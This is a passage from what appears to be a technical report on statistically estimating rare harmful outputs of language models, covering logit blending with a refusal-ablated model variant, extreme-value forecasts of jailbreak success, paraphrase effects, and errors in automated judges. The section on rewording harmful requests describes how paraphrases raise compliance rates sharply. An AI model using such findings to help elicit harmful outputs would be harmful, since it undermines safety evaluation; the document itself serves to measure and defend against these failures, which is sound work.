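Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from 2026, estimates the failure probability of one prompt with the help of a less safe variant of the model. ("Logit" is the technical name for a token's score.) At every token, the software runs both models on the text so far and blends their scores:

blended score = a × original score + (1 − a) × variant score.

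The blend is the original model at a = 1 and the variant at a = 0. The evaluator measures the failure rate at values of a where failures are common, plots the logarithm of the rate against a, and extends a straight line fitted to these points to a = 1.

The case where a single token decides the outcome shows why the line might be straight. In the earlier example, the original model scores the refusal token 7 points above the compliance token. Suppose the variant scores the compliance token 3 points above the refusal token. In the blend, the compliance token then scores 3 − 10a points above the refusal token.

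| Share a of the original | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of compliance | 95% | 50% | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0.091% |

When compliance is unlikely, its probability is close to e^(3 − 10a), so its logarithm falls almost linearly as a rises. A line through the log probabilities at a = 0.5 and a = 0.7 predicts a compliance probability of 0.105% for the original model, close to the true 0.091%. Mixing the two models' probabilities instead of their scores would not give this linear trend. With 90% of the weight on the original model, the probability of compliance would still be nearly 10%.

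Real responses contain hundreds of tokens, and no theorem guarantees that the line is straight for responses that long. The developers found it approximately straight in their tests but warn that it may not be in other settings.

They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and a variant with the internal direction associated with refusal removed. They started with the 200 standard harmful requests in HarmBench and kept those that the original model never complied with in 100 responses. They then drew 100,000 responses from it to each remaining request to see whether it ever complied.

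For each request, the procedure starts at a = 0.95 and lowers a in steps of 0.05, drawing ten responses at each step, until at least half comply. It then moves back towards the original model, drawing between 13 and 100 responses per step, and stops when no response at a step complies. It fits the line to the steps in between. The estimates distinguished requests that had a failure among the 100,000 responses from those that had none as well as plain sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer responses.

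The score for this comparison was the chance that a request with a failure ranks above a request without one. It depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too high. The result supports using the method to find risky prompts, but it gives little evidence about whether the probabilities are right.

The method also beat importance sampling, but the version tested drew complete responses from the unsafe variant, without the token mixing, early switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights under control. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better when both are well tuned. The saving is also measured only in number of responses, although each blended response requires running two models.

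With small samples, the procedure's rule of dropping steps without failures biases the fit, because the observed failure rates at the remaining steps tend to be too high. If the true rate at some step is 2%, 13 responses contain no failure 77% of the time, and the step is dropped. Otherwise, the observed rate is at least 1 in 13, or 7.7%. Small samples also make the extrapolation sensitive to chance, because the last step has the most influence on it but usually has the fewest failures. With measurements at a = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, seeing two failures instead of one at the last step triples the estimate for the original model.

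### When the variant fails in different ways

The method assumes that the failures common in the variant are also the ones that dominate in the original. This is false for the prompt with two types of failure in the section on importance sampling, where type A (open agreement) dominates in the altered model and type B (an apparent refusal that still helps) in the original. If we treat the whole response as a single draw, blending the scores gives these rates:

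| Share a of the original | Type A | Type B | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.001% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 28.5% | 0.002% | 28.5% |
| 0.3 | 5.9% | 0.006% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.99% | 0.013% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.16% | 0.029% | 0.19% |
| 0.9 | 0.025% | 0.062% | 0.087% |
| 1 | 0.010% | 0.090% | 0.100% |

A straight line fits the failure rates from a = 0.1 to a = 0.5 well and predicts a rate of about 0.015% for the original model. The true rate is 0.1%, more than six times as high. Type B failures become more common as the blend approaches the original model, but they are still too rare to notice at a = 0.5. The total failure rate levels off only near a = 1, where sampling takes the most compute.

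A good fit at low values of a is therefore no evidence against this problem. Sampling directly from the original model can reveal it. In the example, 10,000 responses would contain about ten failures, while the line predicts one or two. Checking a failure that users have already reported takes less compute, because the evaluator can calculate its probability under several blends. If that probability rises towards a = 1, the trend is missing that kind of failure.

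### Forecasting the riskiest of many prompts

One can also extrapolate a trend across prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a few hundred tested prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among many thousands of untested ones. They call a prompt's failure probability its "elicitation probability".

Their forecast uses the score

s = −ln(−ln p),

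which rises as p rises. The argument comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three limiting distributions, whatever distribution the draws came from. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the one called the Gumbel distribution. Far out in its tail, the share of prompts with a score above s is approximately

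e^(−(s − u)/b),

where u and b are constants. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is therefore u + b × ln n, a straight line in ln n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the tested set and extend it.

The line means that ln p shrinks in magnitude by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top prompt in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast is that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase.

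| Number of prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.2% | 1.7% |

The choice of this score rests on an analogy with training. When developers train a language model for longer, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. Jones and colleagues suggest that searching through more prompts may act like more training. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it.

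Even if the Gumbel limit is right, the line can bend. A bell curve also has Gumbel-distributed maxima, but its tail thins faster and faster. A line through its one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 points puts the one-in-100,000 point 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the correct value is 4.3. If scores behave like this, forecasts will be too high, and the error will grow with the distance extrapolated. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment on choosing which model should write attack prompts, where their forecasts were slightly too high and the error grew with distance.

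### Forecast accuracy and the proxies behind it

For the main test, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured four Anthropic models, made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of the prompts, and compared the forecasts with the actual values in sets of 10,000 or more. A simpler forecast assumed that all the prompts' scores follow a bell curve. The table shows average errors on a logarithmic scale, converted into factors.

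| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value forecast off by a factor of | Bell-curve forecast off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the new prompts | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure, one response per prompt | 19 | 330 |

The extreme-value forecast is clearly better, but its average error is still large, at a factor of 47. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

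For the first and last rows, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence that they had written for each substance. This takes a single run of the model, whereas sampling thousands of responses to every prompt would have taken too much computation. The result is not a failure probability in this report's sense, because it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Using it may also change which prompts look riskiest, because some prompts may make that exact wording more likely without being more dangerous.

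The middle row uses the probability of one key word, given that the model has already written the start of the sentence. That probability can be high even if the model almost never writes that start. It measures the risk from a user who can write the opening of the model's reply.

In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts per setting. They counted a response as a failure if it contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while reusing the highest value from the tested prompts was off by a factor of about three. When the highest probability was below 50% in the tested set but above 50% in the larger one, the forecast was also above 50% three quarters of the time.

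These errors are smaller partly because the task was easier. The larger sets had at most 10,000 prompts, and the highest probabilities were often large enough that forecasts could not miss by much. Sampling noise would also affect forecasts of far rarer failures. The highest observed rates in a large set are usually too high, as the section on counting explained, so a line through the ten highest can forecast still higher rates in a larger set even when all prompts are equally risky. Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance-sampling estimates in these forecasts, to replace both the fixed sentence and the noisy counts.

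The forecast assumes that the scores stay on the line beyond the tested prompts and that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. An evaluator can check the first assumption by testing ten times as many prompts and comparing the new maximum with the forecast. The researchers made this comparison for sets up to a thousand times larger than the tested one, but real use can involve billions of prompts. They did not test the second assumption, and they note that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. A sample of recent traffic with more high scores than the forecast allows would be evidence against it.

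A forecast estimates how risky the worst of 100,000 prompts is likely to be, but even a correct forecast doesn't identify that prompt or give p_i for any particular prompt.

### Rewording a prompt

A prompt's harm probability can differ greatly from that of its own paraphrases. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful StrongREJECT requests. The rewordings contained no jailbreaks and generally kept the request's meaning, but the harm probabilities still often differed by several orders of magnitude. As described earlier, rewording a request about xenophobic attitudes raised the estimate for Phi-4 from about one in a million to 0.19. On the same request, the estimate rose from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B. The riskiest rewording was the same for Phi-4 and Qwen but different for Llama.

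Some of the lowest estimates may be too low because the proposal model missed a kind of failure, which would exaggerate the jump. Plain sampling avoids this problem, so for 100 of the requests, the researchers sampled the unmodified model 100 times on the original wording and 100 times on the rewording with the highest estimate.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, original wording | Requests with a harmful response, riskiest rewording |
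|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A user who tries several phrasings and resends each one is therefore much more likely to get a failure than we would expect from the original prompt's failure probability. Applying a low upper bound on that probability to paraphrases of the prompt requires evidence about the paraphrases.

### Forecasting untested wordings

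Angell and colleagues also used the 7,725 rewordings to test a forecast. They randomly put 30% of them in an evaluation set and the rest in a set that stood for future use. Let F(t) be the share of evaluation prompts whose estimated failure probability is at most t. The forecast chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is then

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of the evaluation prompts exceed t, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will too. The forecasts closely matched the results from the larger set.

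Because this method uses the observed distribution directly instead of fitting an extreme-value curve, it can't forecast anything worse than the evaluation set contains. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation prompts exceeds t, then F(t) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. But by the counting argument used earlier for responses, up to 0.13% of prompts could still exceed t at 95% confidence, so the chance of at least one among 1,000 new prompts could be as high as 73%.

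The random split also made the test easier. Each request had 25 rewordings, and nearly every request had some in both sets, so the forecasts only had to cover new wordings of familiar requests. A harder test would put all the rewordings of a request in the same set. If the forecasts failed that test, evaluators could not rely on them for new topics.

### Estimates for a distribution of prompts

Some rare-event methods never try to estimate the failure probability of a single prompt. They specify how prompts arise at random and estimate the average

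m = sum over all prompts i of D(i) × p_i,

where D(i) is the probability of drawing prompt i. If m is 10⁻⁵, up to one prompt in 10,000 could still have a failure probability of 10% or more.

Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their inputs were random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, and a "failure" meant that the model gave one chosen token the highest score. The model always took its top token, so every prompt had a p_i of exactly 0 or 1, and m was the share of prompts that triggered the chosen token. They tested three small models on tokens for which this share was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They computed the reference values from 4.3 billion random inputs but limited each method to 65,536 model runs.

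One group of methods used importance sampling on the inputs, and another extrapolated from the model's activations. The better extrapolation method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so n real activations yield n² artificial ones. This assumes the parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure. Finding one can be practically impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate.

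*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) replaces recombination with splitting. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to real activations, then moves a set of artificial activations in stages towards the region where the chosen token wins. The gradient of the fitted distribution guides the moves and keeps the activations near typical ones. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat recombination on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate.

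The estimate depends on the tail of the fitted distribution, and some of the artificial activations may not correspond to any text. For some tokens, especially with hexadecimal inputs, the estimates were far too low, which the researchers traced to a poor fit in the tail. Large random samples revealed the error, but an output with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

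Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, apply importance sampling to school mathematics problems. Each problem template has blanks for names and numbers, which produce about 100,000 equally likely versions. The method learns which values tend to cause errors and samples those more often. In one template, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. The largest reduction in responses needed, compared with uniform sampling, was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another template. The researchers left out combinations of model and template with too few observed errors. The reduction depends on errors being concentrated in a few values. If other values also caused errors but were rarely sampled, the weighted estimate could be too low, and a uniform sample could reveal that.

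The resulting average is a poor guide to the failure rate of a single problem. On one template, gpt-oss-20b had an estimated failure rate of 0.0254%, which could mean that about 25 of the 100,000 versions fail every time and the rest never fail. The study also counts a failure only when the majority vote over several responses is wrong. If a problem produces a wrong answer in 10% of single responses, a majority vote over 16 responses fails at most about six times in 100,000.

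*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting guided by learned representations to estimate jailbreak risk across a whole population of uses, assuming that some fraction of them come from attackers. When attackers made up at least one use in 1,000, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be larger than 2.6%. The estimated risk also depends on the assumed fraction of attackers, which can be checked only with data on real use.

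RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only ordinary access to the model under test. It creates each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and converting them into 40 tokens, using the token representations of a second model, the surrogate. It then applies splitting to the random numbers to find prompts that cause very long or repetitive responses. Using 3,700 prompts, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort would exceed 6,000 tokens on about 0.02% of these random 40-token prompts.

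The estimate can depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. For one Nemotron model, the estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.9% with a small Qwen model. Both numbers can be correct because they describe different sets of prompts. The paper therefore presents them as measurements under controlled conditions, not as forecasts of how often users will see the behaviour. Plain sampling with the same surrogate can test an estimate. In four such comparisons, RareTrap's average estimate fell within the plain-sampling 95% interval. The paper makes no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

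## Errors in labelling failures

So far, a failure has been whatever the judge labels as one. But a judge can flag an acceptable response (a false alarm) or pass one that breaks the rule (a miss). Let p now be the true failure probability, d the judge's detection rate (the share of failures it flags) and f its false-alarm rate (the share of acceptable responses it flags). The share of all responses that the judge flags is then

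m = d × p + f × (1 − p).

### Why false alarms dominate

Suppose the true failure rate p is 10⁻⁴, the judge detects 80% of failures, and its false-alarm rate is 10⁻³. In a million responses, the judge flags 80 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 acceptable responses. Only 7% of the flags are real failures, and the measured rate is 0.00108, which is 10.8 times the true rate. Halving the detection rate would reduce this overestimate only slightly, to 10.4 times the true rate, while halving the false-alarm rate would reduce it to 5.8 times.

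More sampling does not help, because the frequency estimate converges on m rather than p. With a million responses, the 95% interval is about 0.00102 to 0.00114, which is narrow but ten times too high.

A judge must raise very few false alarms to be useful for rare failures. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, gives the general rule. If one case in 100 is positive, a flag is right half the time only if the tool flags true cases at 99 times the rate of other cases. If one case in 10,000 is positive, the ratio must be 9,999, so a judge that detects 80% of failures needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.008%.

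Teams that monitor real products have run into this problem. Pinterest uses an LLM judge to estimate the share of views that go to prohibited content, and it tunes the judge's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, subject to a minimum detection rate, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, 21 automatic evaluators raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 test cases, and only 24 of the flags were correct.

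The MagicSchool team then chose a judge model for each type of failure and rewrote the rubrics to cover only clear failures. For most types, they also ran the judge several times and kept a flag only if every run agreed. This left 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. The new judges also caught all 570 deliberately extreme failures in a separate set. But the team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, and catching extreme failures is weak evidence of how many borderline ones the judges now miss.

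### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows d and f, they can recover p from the measured rate. Regrouping the formula above gives m = f + (d − f) × p, so

p = (m − f)/(d − f).

In the example, this is (0.00108 − 0.001)/0.799, or 10⁻⁴. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in d and f.

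When failures are rare, that uncertainty is the main problem. The correction subtracts more than nine tenths of the measured rate, so a small error in f has a large effect on the result. Taking f to be 0.0009 instead of 0.001 more than doubles the estimate of p, to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴, and taking it to be 0.0011 makes the estimate negative. Lee and colleagues cut their interval off at 0 and 1. An estimate cut off at zero shows that false alarms could explain all of a prompt's flags, but not that the prompt is safe.

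The correction also becomes unstable when d is close to f, because it divides by their difference. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates p, d and f together, restricting d and f to plausible ranges based on a small set of human labels. This keeps p between 0 and 1 and reduces the noise, but it adds bias if the true d or f lies outside its range. In the paper's tests, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and a version that let the judge's error rates vary with its confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

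An evaluator who only wants to test whether p is below a limit can convert that limit into a limit on the measured rate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. In the example, a limit of 10⁻⁴ becomes 108 flags per 100,000 responses. A prompt that never fails would produce 100 flags, so the test still requires a very precise value of f.

### Agreement figures from AIRBench

Broadwater and Broadwater checked their AIRBench judge, GPT-4o-mini, against one of the authors, who labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed on 80.0% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.598. The judge flagged 73 of the 96 responses that the author counted as failures (a detection rate of 76%) and 17 of the 104 others (a false-alarm rate of 16%). All 17 false alarms had the label "non-refusal", meaning that the model had not properly declined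 a harmful task. The author confirmed all 12 responses that the judge had labelled "harmful".

With these error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction turns Qwen's measured failure rate of 7.5% into −15%. The likely cause is that the sample used to estimate the error rates contained too many flagged responses, which makes the estimates of both f and d too high. The judge flagged 45% of the 200 responses in the sample, 100 from each model, but in the full experiment it flagged less than 8% of Qwen's responses and less than 1% of Gemma's.

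The same 200 labels can also give a very different estimate. If the flagged responses in the sample are typical of all flagged responses, and the unflagged ones of all unflagged responses, then 81% of flags are correct, 21% of unflagged responses are failures, and Qwen's true failure rate is about 25%. An evaluator can't use the labels to correct the measured rate without knowing how the 200 responses were chosen.

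Raw agreement is even less informative when failures are rarer. If p is 10⁻⁴, a judge that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. Broadwater and Broadwater also compared two automatic failure criteria on StrongREJECT responses from a model with a safety prompt. The criteria agreed on 98.8% of the responses, but kappa was only 0.387.

### A judge that reports nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders over several turns of conversation. In one batch, the system's automatic check caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, although the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Across all batches, the check caught about 18% of recurring problems.

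When the measured rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate. A run with no flagged responses can still give an upper bound on p if the evaluator knows the detection rate d. If the judge flags none of 10,000 responses, the 95% upper bound on m is 0.03%, and the bound on p is 0.03%/d, or 0.15% for a judge that catches one failure in five. If d could be zero, the run gives no upper bound on p.

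The judge detected most of the problems that this system missed. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes affected the result. The check failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or violated a fixed rule, and it never used the judge's quality scores. The 18% therefore describes the whole system, not the language model's ability to recognise failures. It also counts recurring problems rather than single responses, so it can't serve as d in the correction. The test conversations included more difficult multi-turn cases than normal traffic would, which probably lowered the figure.

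### When the judge misreads one prompt

An average error rate can be wrong for every prompt in the set. Suppose a judge flags every response to one of 1,000 prompts and never raises a false alarm on the others, so its average false-alarm rate is 10⁻³. The flagged prompt might ask about a poisoning in a novel, so every harmless answer contains alarming words. If f is set to the average, the corrected failure probability is 125% for that prompt and negative for every other prompt that never fails.

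Missed failures can be just as systematic. A judge that can't identify a dangerous mixture of two household chemicals will pass every response that recommends it. Ten thousand unflagged responses then provide no evidence that the prompt is safe.

The counts from Angell and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate can be very low for many prompts. For Olmo-3-7B, 257 of the 313 requests had no flags in 10,000 responses each. If the false-alarm rate were the same for every request, it could hardly be above 2 × 10⁻⁵, even if every flag on the other 56 requests were wrong. But the rate may well be much higher for some of those 56, since a plain refusal is probably easier to label than a partial answer.

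Other studies have also found that judges' errors cluster. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge applied checklists written for particular questions, and five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that d − f for the judge Mistral Large on biology questions was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores can reverse a comparison between them, as happened in one of his tests. Lee and colleagues point out that evaluators can reuse error rates on new data if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is truly a failure. Fiedler's results show that this condition does not always hold.

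Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. To find out whether a judge misreads a particular prompt, people have to read responses to that prompt.

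### When the search finds the judge's mistakes

Importance sampling and splitting favour responses that the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong. The ideal proposal model generates responses in proportion to P(x) × h(x), where h(x) is the judge's label. In the running example, 93% of its responses would be false alarms. The estimate would converge quickly, but to 0.00108 instead of the true value of 0.0001. The cross-entropy method has the same problem because it selects the proposal that best reproduces the flagged responses in the trial sample. Angell and colleagues acknowledge judge error as a limitation of their method.

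The hybrid version of Weighted Ensemble sampling also relies on the judge's score in its later stages. If the judge wrongly scores a certain kind of text as a failure, the software copies that text as it would a real failure. The same kind of error occurred in path sampling when the story model got stuck repeating "ru" and the readability index scored the repetition as difficult prose.

These methods do make false alarms easier to remove, because they produce many flagged responses from a small sample. A person can review the flags, and the evaluator can then replace the judge's labels with the reviewer's in the weighted sum. If the ideal proposal produced 500 flagged responses, about 37 would be real failures, enough to estimate the rate of detected failures with a relative standard error of 16%. Plain sampling would need nearly half a million responses to find as many. If the reviewer has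 time for only some of the flags, those with the largest weights matter most.

Failures that the judge misses are harder to recover because, as with a change in the definition of failure, relabelling helps little if the proposal rarely generates them. Weighted Ensemble samples are better here because they still give an unbiased estimate after relabelling, as Liu and colleagues prove. Auditors should draw responses from these samples at random, in proportion to their weights. Otherwise, they will measure the miss rate among the copies rather than among the model's normal responses.

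### What the remedies cost

The table compares how many human labels each remedy needs in the running example to reach a standard error of half the true rate. The calculations for the two kinds of correction use variance formulas from Lee and colleagues and from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). These calculations assume unlimited judge labels and a random sample of human labels. The last row assumes a million judged responses.

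| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 636,000 |
| Prediction-powered correction, no tuning | 408,000 |
| Human labels only, no judge | 40,000 |
| Prediction-powered correction, tuned | 37,600 |
| Review of all flags, plus a random audit of unflagged responses | 9,300 |

The Rogan–Gladen and untuned prediction-powered corrections need far more human labels than an evaluator who doesn't use the judge, because they have to measure the false-alarm rate very precisely. The tuned version gives the judge almost no influence and needs about 6% fewer labels than that evaluator. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge and human scores and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use; here the value is 0.06. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, which may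 be enough for common outcomes, but at p = 10⁻⁴ only about one in 670 samples of 15 responses would contain a failure.

Reviewing flags is efficient because 7% of flagged responses are failures, compared with 0.002% of unflagged ones. The million responses produce only about 1,080 flags, so reviewing them all is the remedy that takes the least work. This removes the false alarms but not the misses, so the resulting estimate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ is 20% too low. The evaluator cannot tell how large that gap is without an audit.

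The 9,300 labels in the last row include about 8,300 unflagged responses. Auditing that many would find no missed failure 85% of the time, so the audit's standard error is a poor guide to how many failures could remain, and an upper bound is more useful. If an evaluator labels 29,956 randomly chosen unflagged responses and finds no failures, the counting formula used earlier for clean runs gives a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁴ on the share of missed failures. At one minute per response, this would take about 500 hours. An evaluator who plans in advance to tolerate one missed failure needs about 47,400 responses for the same bound. In the example, the true share of missed failures is one-fifth of that bound, but an audit of 29,956 responses would still find at least one missed failure 45% of the time.

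An audit of 29,956 responses spread evenly over 300 prompts bounds only the average share of missed failures across the prompts. Each prompt contributes about 100 responses, so its own bound is about 3%. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁴ for every prompt would take almost nine million labels.

Human reviewers also miss failures. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label the same 80 conversations independently, and the annotators agreed on 72, with a kappa of 0.61. One found 15 defects and the other found nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. If auditors recognise only 80% of failures, they need about 37,400 responses instead of 29,956 to support the same bound.

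## Testing whether the estimates are calibrated

Suppose a method estimates that a prompt fails once in 100,000 responses. The direct way to check this is to compare it with a brute-force reference, which is the failure frequency in a very large number of responses to the same prompt. At this rate, 400,000 responses give a relative standard error of 50%, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a reliable estimate may take about a million. Collecting a million responses for each of 313 requests would take a hundred times as many as Angell and colleagues drew for each model. Most published checks therefore use references that are too small to measure the rarest failures.

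### What 10,000 responses can check

If none of 10,000 responses fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 3 × 10⁻⁴. That result is compatible with estimates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and gives little reason to prefer one over the others.

A reference set of 10,000 responses can still expose a large underestimate. If a method reports 10⁻⁵ and the true rate is 10⁻³, the set will contain about ten failures. Even two failures would be strong evidence against the estimate, because a prompt that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ produces two or more in 10,000 responses only 0.5% of the time. If the true rate is instead 10⁻⁸, the estimate of 10⁻⁵ is a large overestimate, but it will almost always pass.

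Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no failures in the reference. This removed about 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, so the comparison provides the least evidence about the safest models and the rarest failures.

Excluding prompts with no observed failures also distorts the comparison for the rarely failing prompts that remain. A prompt with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁵ has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 responses. If it does, its reference rate is at least 10⁻⁴, so a perfectly accurate estimate looks at least ten times too low. At a true rate of 10⁻³, nearly every prompt stays in the comparison and the distortion almost disappears.

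Much larger references have the same problem at lower rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses 4.3 billion random inputs for its benchmark, but at a probability of 10⁻⁹ its reference values still have a relative standard error of 48%. The paper therefore repeats its comparisons without the outputs that appeared fewer than 20 or 50 times. Without them, its splitting method no longer consistently beat recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. But noise in the reference doesn't fully explain splitting's advantage, because splitting still did better on all three models among outputs that appeared 50 to 200 times.

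Another option is to test a method on failures common enough to measure and assume that it works equally well on rarer ones. The same paper tuned its method this way, using outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. This is sensible, but the assumption can fail because an altered model might reproduce every kind of failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses and still miss a kind that occurs once in a million.

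### Checking many prompts together

An evaluator can check many small estimates at once by comparing the total number of failures they predict with the number observed. If 1,000 prompts each have an estimate of 10⁻⁴ and the evaluator draws 100 fresh responses to each, the 100,000 responses should contain about ten failures. When the estimates differ, the expected total is the sum of each estimate times its number of responses. The responses must be new because the method may have been fitted to the old ones.

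If the estimates are right, the total number of failures will be between 4 and 17 about 97.5% of the time, and the chance of seeing no failures is about 1 in 22,000. If there were no failures, the 95% upper bound on the average failure probability would be 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimates would be at least three times too high on average. Overestimating in this way would waste effort but not create false confidence.

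With thirty failures, the 95% interval for the average rate would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, so the estimates would be two to four times too low on average. The evaluator should then check which prompts produced the failures. If they came from 30 different prompts, that would suggest a general underestimate. If they all came from one prompt, the method badly misjudged that prompt but may be right about the rest.

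Ten expected failures are too few to detect smaller errors reliably. If every true rate is twice its estimate, the total number of failures still falls between 4 and 17 about 30% of the time.

A total close to ten is also weak evidence that the estimates for individual prompts are right. Suppose 900 of the prompts never fail and the other 100 each fail once in 1,000 tries on average, ten times their estimated rate. The expected total is still ten. Repeated failures on one prompt could reveal the problem, but there is a 63% chance that no prompt fails more than once. A method that assigns the set's average failure rate to every prompt would pass this check, even though it doesn't distinguish safe prompts from dangerous ones.

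Grouping prompts reduces the number of responses the check needs, because the responses are pooled. If the estimates are 10⁻⁵, ten failures are expected in a million responses, which could be 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Sampling a million responses for each prompt separately would require a billion. A person can also read the few flagged responses and remove the judge's false alarms.

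### Why standard scores favour underestimates

When references are available, error can be measured as log-ratio error, the distance between the estimate and the reference on a logarithmic scale. Estimates a hundred times too high and a hundred times too low both have an error of two powers of ten. The error is infinite when the estimate is zero, so Angell and colleagues raised every estimate below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶. If the reference is 10⁻⁴, a zero then counts as a hundredfold error. A minimum of 10⁻⁵ would reduce that to a tenfold error and make plain sampling look better, because it often gives zeros.

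AUROC, the ranking measure used in the tests of Logit Path Extrapolation, avoids the problem of zeros. It is the chance that a prompt with a failure in the reference ranks above one without. As explained with those tests, it ignores the size of the probabilities. The reference also misclassifies some prompts. Even with 100,000 responses per prompt, a prompt that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ has a 37% chance of showing no failures.

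The Brier score and the log score compare estimates directly with new responses. The Brier score is the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe response. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the estimate gave to the outcome, in units called nats. Both are proper scores, which means that the true probability has the best expected score. But they penalise errors in opposite directions very differently. If the true rate is p and the estimate is q, the expected penalty per response under the log score is

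p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

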